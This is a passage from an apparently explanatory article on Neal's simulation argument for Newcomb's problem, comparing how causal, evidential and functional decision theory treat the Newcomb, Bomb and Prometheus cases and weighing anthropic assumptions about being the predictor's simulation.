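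| What the agent observes | CDT favours one box, or Left, if p is above | p if its policy is one box, or Left | p if its policy is both boxes, or Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full Box B | 1/1,000 | 0.503 | 0.990 |
| A note reporting a bomb in Left | 0.99999 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.5 |
| Omega's story about Prometheus | About 1/10,000 | 0.513 | 0.952 |

If the agent sees that Box B is full, it should take only that box, whatever it expects to do. Planning to take both even strengthens the case for taking one, because the original of such an agent would rarely see a full box, so the agent is probably the simulation. If Box B is empty, the agent should take both boxes, because the predictor simulated only the response to a full box and the agent must therefore be the original.

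If the predictor instead fills Box B for agents that would one-box on seeing it empty, an agent that sees a full box must be the original and should take both boxes. An agent that sees an empty box should take only Box B. The two rules therefore lead to the conformist and contrarian policies, respectively, and each policy has the highest expected payoff under its rule when judged before the game. CDT can reach these policies here while still updating on everything the agent sees.

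The argument is weaker in Bomb. If the agent is the simulation, taking Left saves the original only $100, but if it is the original, taking Left kills it. A CDT agent should take Left only if the chance that it is the original is below 1 in 100,000. If its policy is to take Left, that chance is far lower, because its original would almost never find such a note. If its policy is to take Right, the chance is one half, so Right is better. CDT therefore recommends whichever choice the agent was already confident of making. EDT recommends Left, because taking Left is evidence that the agent is the simulation and that there will be no bomb.

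This gives some support to the defence of FDT that the agent can't know it will burn, but only if the predictor simulated someone reading the note. Otherwise, reading the note proves that the agent is the original. MacAskill could also stipulate that the predictor forecast the response to the note by a method that creates no conscious being. The agent would then know that the bomb was real, and FDT would still recommend Left if the predictor's method depended on the agent's decision procedure.

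If the agent in the Prometheus problem might be Prometheus's simulation, then being alive to hear Omega's story doesn't show that Prometheus approved the blueprint. Omega's word doesn't show it either, since Omega may be part of the simulation. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes Prometheus to create the real agent. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* would take one box for this reason, but wouldn't try to satisfy natural selection, because it doesn't simulate people to find out what they would do. Another commenter accepted the reasoning but would still take both boxes, because they didn't want to be created in another world and didn't mind if someone switched the simulation off.

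The argument doesn't always agree with the policy calculation. In Katsaris's harsher variant, Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose mutilation over $1 million. Suppose again that existing is worth $10 million and the mutilation is as bad as losing $5 million. If the agent expects to choose mutilation, it is about as likely to be the original as the simulation. Choosing mutilation gains the original $5 million if the agent is the simulation, but leaves the original $6 million worse off if the agent is the original, so by CDT the agent should take the money. But if the agent expects to take the money, the original will hardly ever exist, so the agent is almost certainly the simulation and should choose mutilation to make Prometheus create the original. A CDT agent can therefore reach a stable choice only by randomising. If the simulation and the original randomise independently,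 the stable probability of choosing mutilation is 11/12.

### Does accurate prediction require a simulation?

Aaronson calls the predictor's task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you. He imagines a participant who remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in the names of the camp, a counsellor and some candy bars, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. Neal adds that a stray memory or a broken pencil could change the choice, so the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the brain.

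A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that people can base that choice on any memory or feeling they like. Another commenter doubted that people have so much freedom, given their limited computing power. Aaronson then explained that the predictor has to reproduce only those aspects of the agent that could affect the choice.

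The first commenter also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could forecast one-boxing just by checking that a participant knew and accepted it. The predictor wouldn't have to simulate anyone, and the participant would do better to take both boxes. This is a serious difficulty because the argument depends on the simulation, which the predictor needs less as the argument becomes more convincing.

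In 2006, Neal argued that those who disagreed with him should suggest how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. Twenty years later, he showed that sorting people into categories could give fairly good predictions, but he still thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating thoughts. No one knows whether such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, but the coarser features that a predictor could measure may be enough. Neal guesses that a simulation could be conscious and much like the participant, but that for some people it would often make a different choice.

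### Would the simulation be conscious, and would it care?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. An agent that knows it is conscious would then know it is the original, and Neal thinks it should take both boxes. The zombie would go through the same steps, declare itself conscious and take both boxes too, so the predictor would leave Box B empty.

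FDT recommends one box whether or not the simulation is conscious, because the simulation runs the agent's decision procedure either way. Neal says that conscious simulations make FDT superfluous, since CDT then gives the same advice. He can't say whether a predictor's simulation could be too accurate to count as prediction from categories but not accurate enough to be conscious. If it could, FDT and CDT would still disagree about that predictor. A conscious simulation might also be so crude that it notices something wrong with its surroundings. It should then take one box and the original should take both, so the predictor would often be wrong.

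For the possibility of being a simulation to matter, the simulation must also care what happens to the original. It will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, and it will receive no money. Its choice makes no difference to its own fate, so an agent that cares only about itself should choose as if it were the original. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the ordinary problem. In Bomb, a selfish agent would take Right.

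Neal finds it bizarre for a simulation to be indifferent to the original when it thinks almost exactly as the original does and might be the original. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, he argues, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about people very like them would have no reason to care about their own future self. But a future self inherits one's memories and carries on one's life, whereas the original never inherits the simulation's memories of its last few minutes. It therefore seems coherent, though cold, for a simulation to care about its future self and not about the original.

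However, the argument works even if the simulation cares very little about the original. If p is one half, an agent that would be selfish as the original should take one box if, as the simulation, it would value a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent. Neal noted in 2006 that someone who meant to give the money to a good cause would have the same reason to fill Box B whether they were the simulation or the original.

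### How likely is the agent to be the simulation?

If the predictor simulates every participant once, one half is a natural value for p. Suppose instead that it simulates only a fraction s of them and uses methods that need less computation for the rest, and nobody can tell whether they were simulated. Under the self-indication assumption, which treats the agent's existence as evidence that there are more observers, p is s/(1 + s), and the agent should take one box if the predictor simulates more than one participant in 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, p is s/2, and the threshold is about one in 500.

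Neal prefers a third rule, under which people should take account of everything they remember but use only the fact that someone with those memories exists. This rule usually gives the same results as the two assumptions together. The choice between these rules matters little when the threshold for p is 1/1001, but it could matter a great deal in Bomb.

Neal sets aside the suspicion that there is no original and no money, only a simulation. This possibility wouldn't affect the comparison, because neither choice would then matter. The better choice depends on whether the agent is more than a thousandth as likely to be the predictor's simulation as to be the original.

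Counting observers is harder if the participant is a computer program, because the predictor can copy it exactly. Neal asks whether two machines running the same program in identical surroundings would contain two conscious beings or one, and how many a single machine would contain if it performed every step twice to catch errors. If the two machines contain only one being, it makes no sense to ask which of the two it is, so p has no clear meaning. But that being's choice would determine both what the predictor put in Box B and which boxes the original took, so the case for one-boxing would remain.

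### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

In the standard problem, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. An agent that might be the simulation doesn't know this. Neal argues that if the problem's rules exclude this uncertainty, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, and that if they allow it, the agent should take one box. EDT and CDT both recommend one box in that case, so we can't use it to tell which theory is right.

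In his view, the argument still weakens the case for EDT. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and he thinks it is correct for causal reasons in that case. But this can't fully explain why people one-box, because most of Shafir and Tversky's participants did so against an ordinary computer program that they had no reason to think was simulating them.

The simulation argument changes the original problem more than it answers it. One-boxers originally claimed that leaving the $1,000 could be rational even when the choice can't affect what is in Box B. If the agent might be the simulation, the choice might affect Box B, so a two-boxer can accept the whole argument and still reject that claim. The argument also doesn't support one-boxing with Neal's two-category predictor, which simulates nobody.
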